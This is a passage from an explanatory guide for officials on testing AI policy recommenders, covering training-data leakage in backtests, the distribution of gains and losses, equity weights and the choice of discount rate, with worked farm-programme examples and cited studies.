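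### When the model has already read the result

All 40 cases in Yanjie He's benchmark are prominent studies, chosen partly because they were likely to be in the models' training data, so a model may answer correctly by recalling the published result. The models did no better on more frequently cited studies, and the paper takes this as a sign that they were not just recalling known results. This is weak evidence, because there are only 40 cases and all of them are well known.

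Researchers call this problem leakage, and it matters even more in a backtest, which assumes that the recommender does not know the outcome. Leakage usually makes a recommender look more far-sighted than it is. A model trained on reports about Tennessee's sixth-graders can warn that early gains fade, yet give no such warning about a new programme. A good late score on famous cases therefore proves little, but a bad one is more informative, because the model gave the wrong advice even though the answer may have been in its training data. The exception is a programme whose early success got far more attention than its later disappointment. It still makes sense to run the famous cases first, since they take little effort and a failure there is hard to excuse.

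Telling the model to ignore everything after 2013 is unreliable because nobody can check whether it has. Using an older model is better but also has problems. Le and colleagues asked three models about six facts from 2023 or later. Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, answered all six correctly. GPT-3.5 got four right despite its 2021 cut-off, perhaps because some answers were easy to guess or because its developers had added newer text. A small Qwen model got only one right, but reproduced most of the later events when the researchers tested it another way. A few direct questions can therefore reveal that a model has information about later events, but can't rule it out. An old model's score is also weak evidence of how the newer model that the department uses would perform.

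The case file can also reveal the outcome. Le and colleagues found that the summaries of most US bills in their collection revealed whether the bill had passed. Given only the titles of 329 US bills, GPT-3.5 scored 0.55 at predicting passage, barely better than guessing. A file on Tennessee could reveal the answer just as easily by describing the gains as "initial", which implies that they later faded.

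The cleanest remedy is to use results published after the model's training ended. Bierman and colleagues published their high-school results in April 2025, so those results are probably absent from training data that stopped in 2024. The training data may include the programme's early results, but this does no harm because the file would include them anyway.

Unpublished results are better still. Le and colleagues found only three measures that had clearly failed since their main model's cut-off, because a bill doesn't count as failed until the legislature adjourns. So they have set aside 68 predictions to score after the current US Congress ends in January 2027. An official could do the same with Tennessee's pre-school programme. In *Children's Longitudinal Development from Pre-K through High School as Disrupted by COVID-19*, the Institute of Education Sciences describes a project, completed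 in June 2025, that collected the same children's graduation records and college admission test scores. Its summary gives no results for the programme itself. If none have appeared elsewhere, the official can record a forecast now and score it when the results are published.

That forecast would be a real test, because the late result could change again. Durkin and colleagues describe a study of children who attended Head Start decades ago, which found that their gains in test scores faded but that they did better than their siblings as adults. A later study followed the same families for longer and added children from more recent years. It found smaller benefits for the original children and mostly harmful effects for the more recent ones.

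If the official has to use an old case, disguising it can help. The file can move the programme to an invented country, change the names and currency, and scale the number of children. In a separate conversation, the official then asks the model which real programme the file resembles, and drops the case if the model identifies it. A wrong answer doesn't prove that the disguise worked, so the official can also change a relevant fact and see whether the forecast changes. In Tennessee, about 63% of the children who missed out stayed at home with a parent or other carer. A second version of the file could put most of them in good private nurseries instead, which should shrink the expected effect of the programme. If the forecast stays the same, the model is either drawing on what it learned about the original or making little use of the file.

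Prediction models and optimisers are easier to test because engineers can retrain them using only records from before the decision date. Engineers still have to watch for hindsight in the design. If someone adds groundwater to a farm model because wells ran dry in 2015, a backtest that starts in 2005 will overstate how well the model would have worked, because its designers wouldn't have had that warning in 2005.

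The farming region's best test case may be in its own archive. Suppose it subsidised pumps in one valley in the 1990s but not in a similar valley with a separate aquifer, and kept unpublished farm accounts and well readings for both. The official could give the recommender the first three years of records and ask whether to extend the subsidy. The region would then score the advice on farm income in year 3 and on total farm income by year 25. One pair of valleys is a small sample, but no model could have seen the later results in its training data.

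## Work out who gains and who loses

A recommender can forecast a region's total farm income correctly and still propose a policy that leaves most of its farmers worse off. Suppose the region has 2,000 large farms that earn an average of €40,000 a year and 8,000 smallholders who earn an average of €10,000. The table splits each programme's effect between the two groups for a single year between year 4 and year 10.

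| Group | A: total (€ million) | A: per farm | B: total (€ million) | B: per farm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large farms | +12 | +€6,000 | +1 | +€500 |
| Smallholders | −2 | −€250 | +4 | +€500 |
| All farms | +10 | +€1,000 | +5 | +€500 |

Under A, farms gain an average of €1,000 a year, but the smallholders, who run four-fifths of the farms, lose. This could happen if the large farms' bigger harvests pushed down the price of a crop that both groups sell.

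Even these two groups may be too broad. An average loss of €250 could mean that every smallholder loses €250, or that 1,000 of them lose €2,000 each, a fifth of their income, while the other 7,000 lose nothing. To find the larger losses, the official has to group farms by whatever causes the harm, here the crop they sell, as well as by size.

### People missing from the records

Recommenders that learn from data can make this problem worse, because poorer people often leave fewer records. *Poverty Targeting with Imperfect Information* (2025) points out that governments running cash transfers in developing countries rarely observe the incomes of the households they want to reach. Data from richer places has gaps too, and the European Union's survey of farm accounts has long excluded farms below a minimum economic size.

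Suppose the region's records cover 1,800 of the large farms but only 2,000 of the smallholders. The average gain from A in these records is about €2,700 per farm, so a recommender that multiplied this average by 10,000 farms would forecast a total gain of €27 million instead of €10 million. The forecast for B would still be €5 million, because B gives every farm the same gain. The missing smallholders would increase A's apparent lead from €5 million to €22 million.

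Statisticians can correct for this by counting each recorded smallholder four times. That works if the recorded smallholders resemble the others, but those who keep accounts may well be richer than those who don't.

### Why effects on groups need bigger samples

A study can include every group and still have too few people in each to show who loses. The earlier training trial, with 2,000 people on each side, had a margin of error of about €930 for the average effect. With n people on each side, the margin is

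1.96 × €15,000 × √(2/n)

where €15,000 is the standard deviation of yearly earnings. If single parents make up a tenth of the participants, there are only 200 of them on each side, and the margin for their effect is about €2,900. The course could cost single parents €1,500 a year without the trial giving any clear sign of it.

Showing that the course affects two groups differently is harder still. If the groups are equal in size, each has half the participants, so the margin of error for each group's effect is √2 times as wide as for the average effect. Subtracting one estimate from the other combines their errors, which widens the margin by another factor of √2. The margin for the difference is therefore twice as wide as for the average effect. Because margins shrink with the square root of the sample size, the trial needs four times as many people to estimate the difference as precisely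 as the average effect.

| Question | Participants needed for a margin of about €930 |
|---|---|
| What is the average effect? | 4,000 |
| Does the effect differ between two equal groups? | 16,000 |
| What is the effect on a group that makes up a tenth of participants? | 40,000 |
| Does the effect on that tenth differ from the effect on everyone else? | 44,000 |

Differences between groups are often smaller than the average effect, which raises the required sample size further. To detect a difference half as large as the average effect with the same reliability, the trial needs 16 times as many people as it does to detect the average effect, even when the groups are the same size.

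A report that found "no significant differences between groups" may therefore have been unable to detect any. An official who cares about single parents can ask the evaluators to recruit 4,000 single parents, which is much cheaper than running a trial of 40,000 people.

Searching through many groups creates the opposite problem, because some may appear to differ only by chance. If a policy affects everyone equally and software checks 20 separate groups at the usual 5% significance level, the chance that at least one appears to differ is about 64%. The official should therefore name the important groups in advance and treat differences the software finds in any other groups as possibilities to check with new data.

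### When a proxy means different things for different groups

A larger sample does not help if the system measures the wrong thing, and a proxy can be fair to one group and unfair to another. A clear example comes from American health systems, which use commercial prediction models to choose patients for extra help. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a widely used model of this kind.

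The model used health costs as a proxy for health needs. But Black patients had less access to care, so the health system spent less on them than on equally ill White patients. The model therefore gave them lower scores. At any given score, Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients, with more signs of uncontrolled illness.

The system's racial bias more than halved the number of Black patients it identified for extra help. Black patients made up 17.7% of those who qualified, and the researchers calculated that removing the disparity would raise that share to 46.5%. They calculated this by replacing healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it.

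Obermeyer and colleagues also trained new models to predict different things from the same data. Among the patients with the highest scores, about 14% were Black in the model that predicted costs, compared with about 27% in the model that predicted the number of active chronic illnesses. The researchers then worked with the original model's developer on a version that predicted a mixture of health and cost, which reduced the bias by 84%. Most of the bias came from the choice of what to predict, so nobody had to give the model a patient's race or set a quota.

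An ordinary accuracy test can miss this kind of bias. Suppose two people have equally severe diabetes and heart disease. One sees a specialist regularly and costs $12,000 a year, while the other can't get time off work for appointments and costs $8,000. A model that predicts both costs perfectly will still rank the second person lower. To find the bias, an official has to take people from different groups with the same score and compare them on something closer to the real aim, such as blood pressure.

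Farm income can mislead in the same way if the region measures it by sales. When a smallholder loses vegetables the family would have eaten, sales stay the same, so the records show no loss.

### The poorest people and the people who gain most

Even with a good measure of need, policymakers still have to decide whom a programme should serve. An employment office can offer its course to the jobseekers least likely to find work without it, or to those whose chances it would improve most. Either rule can look like "targeting the people who need it", but they may select different people.

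*Targeting Impact versus Deprivation* (Haushofer, Niehaus and colleagues, 2022) compares the two rules for cash grants in rural Kenya. The charity GiveDirectly gave households with thatched roofs about $1,000 each, roughly three-quarters of average annual household spending. A lottery decided which of 653 villages received the grants. The researchers surveyed households between 9 and 31 months after the payments were due to start, and the main analysis used 4,749 of them.

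They then used a machine-learning method that combines many decision trees to predict how poor each household would be without a grant and how much it would gain from one. The predictions used 16 facts that a real programme could collect, such as household size and whether the family kept livestock. To avoid overfitting, the researchers classified each household with a model that was not trained on its results. The table compares the half of households predicted to be poorest without a grant with the half predicted to gain most from one. The amounts are in dollars adjusted for Kenyan prices.

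| Outcome | Level per person without a grant: poorest half | Level per person without a grant: highest-gain half | Household gain: poorest half | Household gain: highest-gain half | Share of the highest-gain half who were also in the poorest half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumption | 503 | 911 | 247 | 405 | 26% |
| Assets | 53 | 336 | 154 | 188 | 26% |
| Income | 170 | 323 | 79 | 94 | 45% |

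If need and gain were unrelated, the overlap would be 50%. For consumption and assets it was about 25%, so a government that switched from targeting by need to targeting by gain would replace most of the recipients.

Household size was the best predictor of both poverty and gains from the grant. Larger households were less poor even without the grant, and they gained more from it, perhaps because they could spare someone to start a business. Households headed by widows and those with few working-age adults seemed to gain less.

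The gains are less certain than the table suggests. For consumption, the researchers' preferred 95% interval for the highest-gain half runs from gaining 31 less to gaining 268 more, although a separate test strongly rejected equal gains for every household. For assets and income, neither method showed a clear difference. It was hard to measure how effects varied, even in an experiment that was very large for the field.

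The choice of method also mattered. Ordinary regression, which many programmes use for targeting, predicted that the households it selected as the best recipients would gain 816 in consumption, but they gained 354. The decision-tree method predicted a gain of 325 for the households it selected, and they gained 443. *Comparing Targeting Strategies for Maximizing Social Welfare with Limited Resources* (2024) also found problems with prediction accuracy across a range of trials. Choosing people by predicted gain did much better than choosing them by risk when the predictions were accurate, but most of the trials had too little information to make them accurate.

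To judge which half a government should prefer, Haushofer and colleagues used a formula in which extra money matters less to people who already have more. They expressed how much less as the certain sum a person would accept in place of a coin toss for $100 or nothing. That sum is $50 for someone who values every dollar equally, and it shrinks the more quickly the value of extra money falls. A planner using the formula would prefer the highest-gain half until the sum fell to about $36 to $38. At $33, the strongest setting they tried, a planner who could pick any households would still choose between 41% and 64% of recipients from outside the poorest half. In the version published in 2025, they conclude that targeting only the poorest is unattractive unless the planner's preferences are "extremely redistributive".

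They also warn that choosing recipients by how much they would gain may deepen inequality. If a group gains little because others discriminate against it, this rule would deny it help because of that discrimination. One answer is to give grants to the households that can use them best and spend other money on removing whatever holds the poorest back.

### How equity weights work

An equity weight makes the trade-off explicit. A common formula is

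weight = (average income / the group's income)^η

The exponent η (eta) sets how much more a euro counts when it goes to a poorer person. If η is 0, a euro counts the same for everyone. If η is 1, a euro counts twice as much for someone with half the income, so a 1% gain in income counts equally for rich and poor.

Average farm income in the region is €16,000, so with an exponent of 1 the weight is 0.4 for large farms and 1.6 for smallholders. Only the ratio between these weights affects the ranking, so each euro for a large farm can count once and each euro for a smallholder four times. A then scores 12 − (4 × 2) = 4, and B scores 1 + (4 × 4) = 17.

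| Exponent | Times a smallholder's euro counts | A's score | B's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.44 | 1.83 | 8.3 | 8.3 |
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 17 |
| 1.3 | 6.1 | −0.1 | 25.3 |

The ranking changes when a smallholder's euro counts about 1.8 times as much as a large farmer's. At an exponent of 1.3, A scores slightly below zero, so having no programme would be better than A.

That last exponent comes from HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2026), the British government's guide to appraising policies. Its formula uses the national median income instead of the average and adjusts for household size. Analysts who use the weights must also show the unweighted figures. The exponent is an estimate of how quickly extra income loses value as people get richer. HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance discounting* cites estimates of 1.3 and 1.5 for the same quantity, but assumes 1.0 when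 it sets the discount rate.

An official can apply the same arithmetic to the Kenyan grants. The highest-gain half gained 1.64 times as much consumption as the poorest half, so the poorest half is the better choice if a dollar counts more than 1.64 times as much for them as for the highest-gain half. Based on average consumption per person, a dollar counts 1.8 times as much for the poorest half with an exponent of 1, and about 2.2 times as much with an exponent of 1.3. Both exponents favour the poorest half, and few people would call an exponent of 1 extremely redistributive.

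This rough check doesn't refute the study, because it ignores differences between households within each half, which the researchers took into account. They also report broadly similar results with a formula based on ratios of income. But the check shows why an official should ask for the exact weight at which a recommendation changes, since "extremely redistributive" can mean different things to different people.

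### Arguments against weighting

Critics object that equity weights hide political choices in a technical calculation. They have a point, because an official who wants B to win can keep raising the exponent until it does, which an unweighted total would at least prevent.

But leaving the weights out is also a choice. It treats €100 as equally valuable to a farmer who earns €10,000 and one who earns €40,000, which few people would defend if asked. Any rule for choosing recipients implies such a judgement, whether or not its designers discussed it. *(Machine) Learning What Policies Value* (2022) infers the preferences that would justify a programme's rule. According to Haushofer and colleagues, these preferences place value on both reaching poor people and achieving large gains. To limit manipulation, a ministry can set the exponent before anyone sees the results and publish the unweighted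 totals as well.

Economists often make a different objection, that a government should choose the policy with the largest total gain and compensate the losers through taxes and transfers. In the farm example, this works well on paper. If the region adopted A and moved €6 million a year from large farms to smallholders, the smallholders would gain €4 million, the same as under B, and the large farms would still gain €6 million, which is €5 million more than under B.

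Moving money has a cost, since taxes discourage some useful activity and officials have to run the scheme. To match B, the smallholders need €6 million, and the large farms can give up at most €11 million before they would prefer B. Compensation therefore beats B as long as delivering one euro to the smallholders costs the large farms less than about €1.83. The ranking of A and B also changes when a smallholder's euro is given a weight of 1.83, because both figures are 11 divided by 6. If the region can deliver a euro to smallholders for €1.50, A with compensation can give both groups more than B in these years, so valuing a smallholder's euro four times as much as a large farm's is no reason to choose B.

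The argument fails if the compensation is never paid. A recommendation that mentions possible compensation but includes no levy, budget or payment date is a recommendation for A alone, under which smallholders lose €250 a year. The official should score the package the government will actually adopt. A one-off payment in year 4 would not help smallholders who lose income in year 9.

Compensation also requires the government to find the losers. Many developing countries use a *proxy means test*, which predicts how poor a household is from facts such as its size and possessions. *Poverty Targeting with Imperfect Information* reports that more flexible machine learning can predict income more accurately, but the improvement in targeting is often modest. *What Would it Cost to End Extreme Poverty?* (2026) suggests training the payment rule to reduce poverty directly, instead of predicting poverty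 first and deciding payments afterwards.

### The group table, the flip weight and the missing people

The official names the groups before seeing any results. Income is one way to divide people, but the official should also group them by how the policy affects them, since farmers who sell the same crop or share an aquifer may lose together. For each group, the table should list the number of people, their usual income, the change per person with its margin of error, and the source of the estimate. Someone still has to work out who loses, even though a language model may favor more equal outcomes when a question mentions inequality.

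If the estimate for a group comes from applying the average effect to everyone, the table should include a note explaining this. Otherwise the official may read the estimate as evidence that every group gains.

The next step is to find the weight at which the advice flips. With two groups and two policies, it is

(A's effect on the richer group − B's effect on the richer group) / (B's effect on the poorer group − A's effect on the poorer group)

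For the farm programmes, this is (12 − 1) / (4 + 2), or 1.83. *The Green Book* calls this kind of threshold a switching value. With more than two groups, the official can vary the exponent instead and record where the ranking changes. In this example, the ranking changes at 0.44, well below the values HM Treasury uses. People who disagree about whether the exponent should be 1.0 or 1.5 can therefore still agree on B if compensation is unavailable.

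The flip weight depends on the estimated effects, and the smallholders' loss is probably the least certain of them. If a smallholder's euro counts four times, B stays ahead unless smallholders gain more than about €156 each under A. The region has to distinguish a loss of €250 from a gain of €156. If yearly incomes vary with a standard deviation of €4,000, it would need to compare about 750 smallholders in A with 750 outside it. With only 100 in each group, the margin of error would be about €1,100, which is too large to tell the loss from the gain.

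Finally, the official lists the people who don't appear in the data, including those not yet born.

| Who is missing | Why | How to learn about them |
|---|---|---|
| Very small farms | The survey has a minimum size | Visit a random sample of villages |
| Seasonal workers | They have no farm to record | Interview them at harvest time |
| Households with shallow wells | The model covers only farms | Ask the local health office and well drillers |
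| Farmers who have given up | They dropped out of the survey | Trace people from old survey lists |

Finding these people takes money that could go to the programme. *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems* (2026) examines this trade-off for cash transfers in Ethiopia, where a programme can spend more on payments or on collecting data from more households so that its model can assess them.

To decide how hard to look for hidden losses, the official can work out how large they would have to be to change the decision. Suppose the minister rejects equity weights, so A leads by €5 million a year, and 5,000 households in the region have unrecorded shallow wells. If B doesn't affect these households, they would each have to lose more than €1,000 a year under A to reverse the ranking. A local well driller can probably say whether losses that large are plausible.

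## Decide how much later years and future people count

Two officials can accept the same forecast for every year of the two farm programmes and still choose differently because one cares more about year 30. Better data won't end that disagreement, because data can show how fast incomes grow or what interest savers earn, but not how much a loss to someone not yet born should count. Any recommendation based on adding up effects over time depends on a judgment about this, even if it counts all years equally.

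### The farm programmes in present values

Economists convert a later amount into its *present value*, the sum today that they treat as equally valuable:

present value = amount in year t / (1 + r)^t

Here r is the discount rate. The present value of €1 million in year 30 is €412,000 at 3% and €131,000 at 7%. The table shows each programme's total present value over 40 years, in millions of euros.

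| Discount rate | A: pumping and fertiliser | B: soil and water conservation | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | −20 | 182 | B by 202 |
| 3% | 27.0 | 98.6 | B by 71.6 |
| 7% | 45.0 | 50.9 | B by 5.9 |
| 10% | 46.9 | 34.0 | A by 12.9 |

The ranking changes at a discount rate of about 7.7%. A does better as the rate rises from 0% to 10%, because discounting shrinks its late losses much more than its early gains.

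A learning system's yearly discount factor γ corresponds to a discount rate of 1/γ − 1, so a factor of 0.95 means a rate of 5.3% and a factor of 0.9 means 11.1%. The farm ranking therefore changes at a factor of about 0.93. An engineer who lowered the factor from 0.95 to 0.9 would switch the advice from B to A without the ministry approving an 11% discount rate.

### The Ramsey rule

Economists often start from the Ramsey rule, named after Frank Ramsey, who wrote about national saving in 1928. If a society gives up €1 today and gets back €(1 + r) next year, the rule determines the lowest r that makes the exchange worthwhile.

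One reason to value next year's euro less than today's is *pure time preference*, which means giving well-being less weight simply because it comes later. If the yearly rate of pure time preference is δ, next year's well-being is divided by 1 + δ.

People will also probably be richer next year, so an extra euro will do less for them. If their consumption grows at rate g, the value of an extra euro is divided by (1 + g)^η. The exponent η, called the *elasticity of marginal utility*, works like the one in equity weights but compares richer and poorer years instead of richer and poorer people.

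The exchange breaks even when

(1 + r) / [(1 + δ)(1 + g)^η] = 1

For small percentages, this is very close to

r = δ + ηg

With pure time preference of 0.5%, an elasticity of 1 and growth of 2%, the rate is 2.5%.

The rule can also give a negative discount rate. If a region's people got 1% poorer every year, the same preferences would give a rate of −0.5%, so a euro would count slightly more in later years than it does now. An official who discounts heavily because "future generations will be richer" should check that the people who will bear the loss will be richer.

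### Why Stern and Nordhaus disagreed

The rule helps explain a dispute about climate change. In 2006 the economist Nicholas Stern published a review for the British government that called for large, early cuts in emissions. William Nordhaus, an economist who later won a Nobel prize for his work on climate, favoured a more gradual start. Much of their disagreement came from using different discount rates.

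| | Stern | Nordhaus |
|---|---|---|
| Pure time preference (δ) | 0.1% | 1.5% |
| Elasticity (η) | 1 | 2 |
| Growth (g) | 1.3% | 2% |
| Discount rate | 1.4% | 5.5% |

At Stern's rate, €1 million of damage in 100 years has a present value of about €249,000. At Nordhaus's, it is about €4,700.

Pure time preference explains only 1.4 points of the 4.1-point gap, and growth and the elasticity explain the rest. The dispute is therefore only partly about whether future people matter as much as those alive today, though people often describe it that way. Nordhaus's higher elasticity can even seem like the more egalitarian choice, because it gives people today more weight on the grounds that they are poorer than their descendants will be.

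The dispute between Stern and Nordhaus would not affect the choice between the farm programmes. Programme B leads by about 135 to 8 at Stern's discount rate and by 64 to 41 at Nordhaus's. A recommender with a yearly discount factor of 0.9 uses twice Nordhaus's rate.

### Markets or ethics

Nordhaus chose his figures so that the rule would match the returns investors earn. The best argument for this approach is that a government could invest its money instead of spending it on a project with a lower return. €1 million invested at 5% grows to €7 million in 40 years. A conservation scheme that returns 2% a year would produce €2.2 million over the same period, so choosing it to help future people would leave them worse off.

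The main reply is that the investment helps future people only if someone keeps it for them. If the region chooses A and spends the income, whoever farms there in year 30 will have dry wells and no fund to compensate them. This is the same problem of unpaid compensation, except that these losers can't vote or sue. Market rates also reflect taxes, risk and the preferences of people trading today.

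Stern's approach starts from ethics. Its best argument is that a person's date of birth is no reason to count their suffering less. Ramsey called discounting later enjoyments "ethically indefensible". A farmer who would rather have money now is deciding about their own life, but a government that discounts the year 2076 is mostly deciding for other people. With pure time preference of 1.5%, well-being 50 years from now counts less than half as much as the same well-being today. Stern's rate of 0.1% only allows for the chance that humanity dies out.

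Critics reply that if every future generation counts equally and investment keeps earning returns, the present generation may have to save a huge share of its income for descendants who will be richer anyway. A higher elasticity reduces the required saving, but it also raises the discount rate. Critics also argue that economists have no special authority to replace voters' preferences with their own ethics.

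The two approaches can give similar rates. Freeman and Groom (2026) used both in *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, an independent report for the British Treasury. Their version of the Ramsey rule gave a rate of 1.875% for risk-free benefits, while inflation-protected British government bonds maturing in 10 to 40 years were yielding between 1.7% and 2.2%.

The gap was larger when they allowed for risk. A project that pays off mainly when the economy is booming is worth less than its average return suggests, because people need the money least then. For a typical public project, Freeman and Groom would add 0.5 percentage points to the discount rate on welfare grounds, or 1.9 based on financial markets, for totals of about 2.4% and 3.9%. B is clearly the better option at either rate.

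### Can a low rate justify almost anything?

A more practical objection is that low discount rates let speculative benefits in the far future outweigh urgent needs today. Suppose a €100 million research programme has a claimed 1-in-1,000 chance of producing €1 trillion of benefits in 200 years. The expected benefit is €1 billion, which at 3% has a present value of €2.7 million, far below the programme's cost. At 1%, the present value is €137 million, more than the €120 million of benefits that clinics could provide now for the same €100 million.

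The objection identifies a real danger, but a high discount rate is a poor remedy. It would shrink a well-documented harm, such as a landfill that will leak in 200 years, by the same proportion as the invented benefit. The weak point in the proposal is the 1-in-1,000 chance. If the true figure is 1 in 10,000, the programme fails at a 1% discount rate too. Nobody has the evidence to tell those two probabilities apart, so an official should challenge the forecast directly.

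The Ramsey rule also helps protect people in need today. With 2% growth and an elasticity of 1, the discount rate cannot fall below 2% unless pure time preference is negative. Anyone who proposes 1% is therefore assuming slower growth or a lower elasticity, and should have to defend that assumption.

### Rates that fall over time

Martin Weitzman, a Harvard economist, argued in 1998 that uncertainty about future discount rates is itself a reason to use lower rates for the distant future. Suppose the right rate will turn out to be either 1% or 7% permanently, with equal probability. We have to average the present values under the two rates, rather than average the rates themselves to get 4%. The table shows the calculation for a benefit of €100.

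| Years away | Value at 1% | Value at 7% | Average value | Single rate that gives this average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | €99.01 | €93.46 | €96.23 | 3.9% |
| 10 | €90.53 | €50.83 | €70.68 | 3.5% |
| 50 | €60.80 | €3.39 | €32.10 | 2.3% |
| 100 | €36.97 | €0.12 | €18.54 | 1.7% |

A benefit 100 years away is worth almost nothing today when discounted at 7%, so the average depends almost entirely on the 1% case. The single rate that gives the same average keeps falling towards 1% as the benefit gets further away.

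The economist Christian Gollier replied that the same uncertainty can raise the rate instead. If €100 is invested today at an unknown rate of 1% or 7%, its average value after 100 years is about €43,500, which corresponds to a single rate of 6.3%. Weitzman and Gollier later reconciled the two calculations by including how much people would value extra money in each possible future. The rate then falls, provided the uncertainty is about something lasting, such as the long-run growth rate.

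Freeman and Groom used British consumption data from 1830 to 2025 to estimate how far the discount rate falls over time. They found that ordinary ups and downs in growth were too small and too brief to lower it much. The rate fell substantially only when they allowed for the possibility of the economy settling into a different growth pattern. They estimated a drop of 0.75 percentage points by year 100, with little further decline after that.

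Discount rates that fall for more distant years can also lead a government to change its mind without learning anything new. If the rate is 3% for the first 30 years and 2.5% after that, the government applies 2.5% to the years from 2061 to 2065 when it assesses a project in 2026, but 3% when it reassesses the project in 2036. A project that barely passes in 2026 could fail in 2036, even if every forecast has come true.

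### Losses that money cannot replace

All of these positions assume that a large enough gain can make up for any loss. Some economists and philosophers reject this for losses that are permanent and have no substitute, such as the extinction of a species. They would set a limit that no policy may cross, whatever its benefits. Their best argument is that a richer generation can buy better pumps but can't restore a collapsed aquifer, so money can't compensate it for the loss.

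The main objection to an absolute limit is that keeping it can have an unlimited cost, which poor people may have to bear. Almost every road or reservoir permanently destroys something. Many supporters therefore let a limit give way when the cost of keeping it becomes intolerable. That is more workable, but it treats crossing the limit as a very large cost that other costs can outweigh.

Even someone who accepts trade-offs has a reason to treat permanent losses differently. Suppose heavy pumping would bring the farming region €60 million, but has a 50% chance of compacting the ground and permanently reducing how much water the aquifer can hold, a loss of €100 million. The expected loss is €50 million, so pumping now has an expected value of €10 million and passes an ordinary appraisal.

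Suppose a one-year survey could establish whether the ground is safe. If the region waits for the result, it has a 50% chance of going ahead a year late, for a gain with a present value of €58.3 million at a 3% discount rate. If the ground is unsafe, it doesn't pump and loses nothing. Waiting is therefore worth about €29 million before the cost of the survey, almost three times as much as pumping immediately. Economists call this a *real options* calculation because it values keeping a choice open. Freeman and Groom recommend this method for extinction and other irreversible effects.

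Freeman and Groom do not want a special low discount rate for the environment. HM Treasury had already rejected one in its *Environmental discount rate review conclusion*, preferring to raise the price of an environmental benefit as it becomes scarcer. Freeman and Groom propose that, by default, the value of services from nature should grow as fast as incomes. With income growth of 1.5% and a discount rate of 3%, the year-50 benefit from a wetland service worth €1 million a year today has a present value of about €480,000, compared with €228,000 if its price stays fixed. If an AI's recommendations use fixed prices, lowering the discount rate corrects only part of the short-term bias.

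### What British and American guidance requires

Britain lowered its discount rate in 2026. The old rate of 3.5% came from the Ramsey rule, with 0.5% for pure time preference, 2% for growth multiplied by an elasticity of 1, and 1% for catastrophic risk. The growth figure was an average for 1949 to 1999. Freeman and Groom recommended cutting it to 1.5% and raising the elasticity to 1.25, to match the exponent they propose for equity weights. They also subtracted 0.5 percentage points because the chance of an economic disaster makes it worth saving more. The result was 1.875%, which they rounded to 2% after comparing it with bond yields and foreign guidance. They then added 1% for risk, for a total of 3%.

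The Treasury announced in September that it would lower the rate, according to Reuters' *Britain eases infrastructure approval rules to boost investment* (2026). In November the University of York (2026) reported that the Budget had confirmed a headline rate of 3%. Ministers accepted 15 of the review's 23 recommendations in full and five in part, and promised to review the rate every five years.

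| Years ahead | British rate before the change | Rate Freeman and Groom recommend |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 30 | 3.5% | 3% |
| 31 to 75 | 3% | 2.5% |
| 76 to 125 | 2.5% | 2.25% |
| After 125 | Outside the calculation | Separate analysis of the effects on welfare |

Each rate applies only to its own stretch of years, so a benefit in year 40 is discounted at the first rate for 30 years and at the next for ten. Under the recommended rates, a benefit 100 years away would count for about 8% of its full value, up from about 5%. Because ministers did not accept every recommendation, an official should take the rates after year 30 from the formal response that HM Treasury published with its *Green Book Discount Rate Review 2026* (2026).

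Freeman and Groom also proposed a rate of 1.5% for projects that pay off mainly in a national disaster, such as preparing for a pandemic. Soil conservation would probably not qualify, even if it helps most in a drought, because a bad harvest in one region is not a national disaster.

The United States has moved towards higher rates. The 2003 version of Circular A-4, the White House's guide to analysing regulations, tells agencies to use both 3% and 7%, the latter an estimate of the return on private capital. In November 2023 the Biden administration replaced both with a central rate of 2%. *Circular A-4* (2025), a journal article on the revision, explains that agencies were to account for lost private investment through a "shadow price of capital". They would count each dollar of lost investment as more than a dollar, then discount everything at the same low rate. The rate would have fallen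 gradually to 1.1% for effects in the distant future, according to the law firm Bergeson & Campbell.

The new version applied to proposed rules from March 2024 and lasted less than a year. President Trump's Executive Order 14192 revoked it in early 2025 and restored the 2003 version, as EDGI's *Changes to EPA’s COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy* describes. The new version was still withdrawn in February 2026, according to Cordes (2026), who had reviewed the draft for the government. In April 2025 the White House budget director also restored the 1992 version of Circular A-94, the guide for federal spending programmes, in the memo *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94* (Vought, 2025). That version uses 7% as its standard rate.

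If a safety rule would prevent an accident ten years from now, the benefit keeps 82% of its value at a 2% discount rate, 74% at 3% and 51% at 7%. An AI tool that looks for regulations to rescind could therefore rank the same rules differently depending on which administration's guidance it follows.

In the farm example, American guidance would require results at 3% and 7%, and B wins at both. But at 7%, B's lead is small enough that A would win if B's income from year 4 were below about €4.4 million a year instead of €5 million. At 3%, that income would have to fall below about €1.5 million a year.

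### Report several rates and the switching rate

An official who receives a recommendation should first find the discount rate behind it. For an optimiser, the official can calculate the rate from the discount factor. A language model may have no stated rate, but the official can infer one from the earlier test, which moves the same loss from year 2 to year 20. The invented ratings in that test implied a factor of 0.94, or a rate of about 6%. In either case, the official should recalculate the totals in a spreadsheet so that the rate is visible and easy to change.

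| Rate | Reason for including it | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | Shows the totals before discounting | −20 | 182 |
| 3% | British headline rate, and the lower American one | 27.0 | 98.6 |
| 7% | The higher American rate | 45.0 | 50.9 |
| 7.7% | *Switching rate*, where the ranking changes | 46 | 46 |
| 11.1% | The recommender's own setting | 46.6 | 29.7 |

To find the switching rate, the official subtracts B's yearly figures from A's and looks for the rate at which the differences have a total present value of zero. Most spreadsheets have an internal rate of return function that does this. There can be more than one such rate if the differences switch between positive and negative more than once. For example, a mine with high costs at the start, profits in the middle and an expensive clean-up at the end may look worthwhile at moderate rates but not at low or high ones. Plotting the total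 present value at rates from 0% to 15% would show this.

With a switching rate of 7.7%, people who favour discount rates of 1.4%, 3% or 5.5% can all support B without agreeing on which rate is right. If the ranking changed at 2.5%, the recommendation would depend on the choice of rate, and the minister should know that before signing.

Freeman and Groom would object to part of this procedure. They recommend that British appraisals stop testing different discount rates, because a present value is supposed to express the government's single best view of social welfare. A department could also pick whichever rate favours the project it prefers. They would address fairness between generations by showing the undiscounted effects for each year.

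Their objection is a good reason to fix the official rate in advance and use it for the formal result. The other rates are for testing whether the AI's advice depends on a rate the government never chose. The official can keep that table in the file on the recommender and put the yearly figures next to the formal result, so that the minister sees that the wells fail in year 11.

Irreversible effects need a separate list, because a present value can hide them at any rate. For Programme A, it might look like this:

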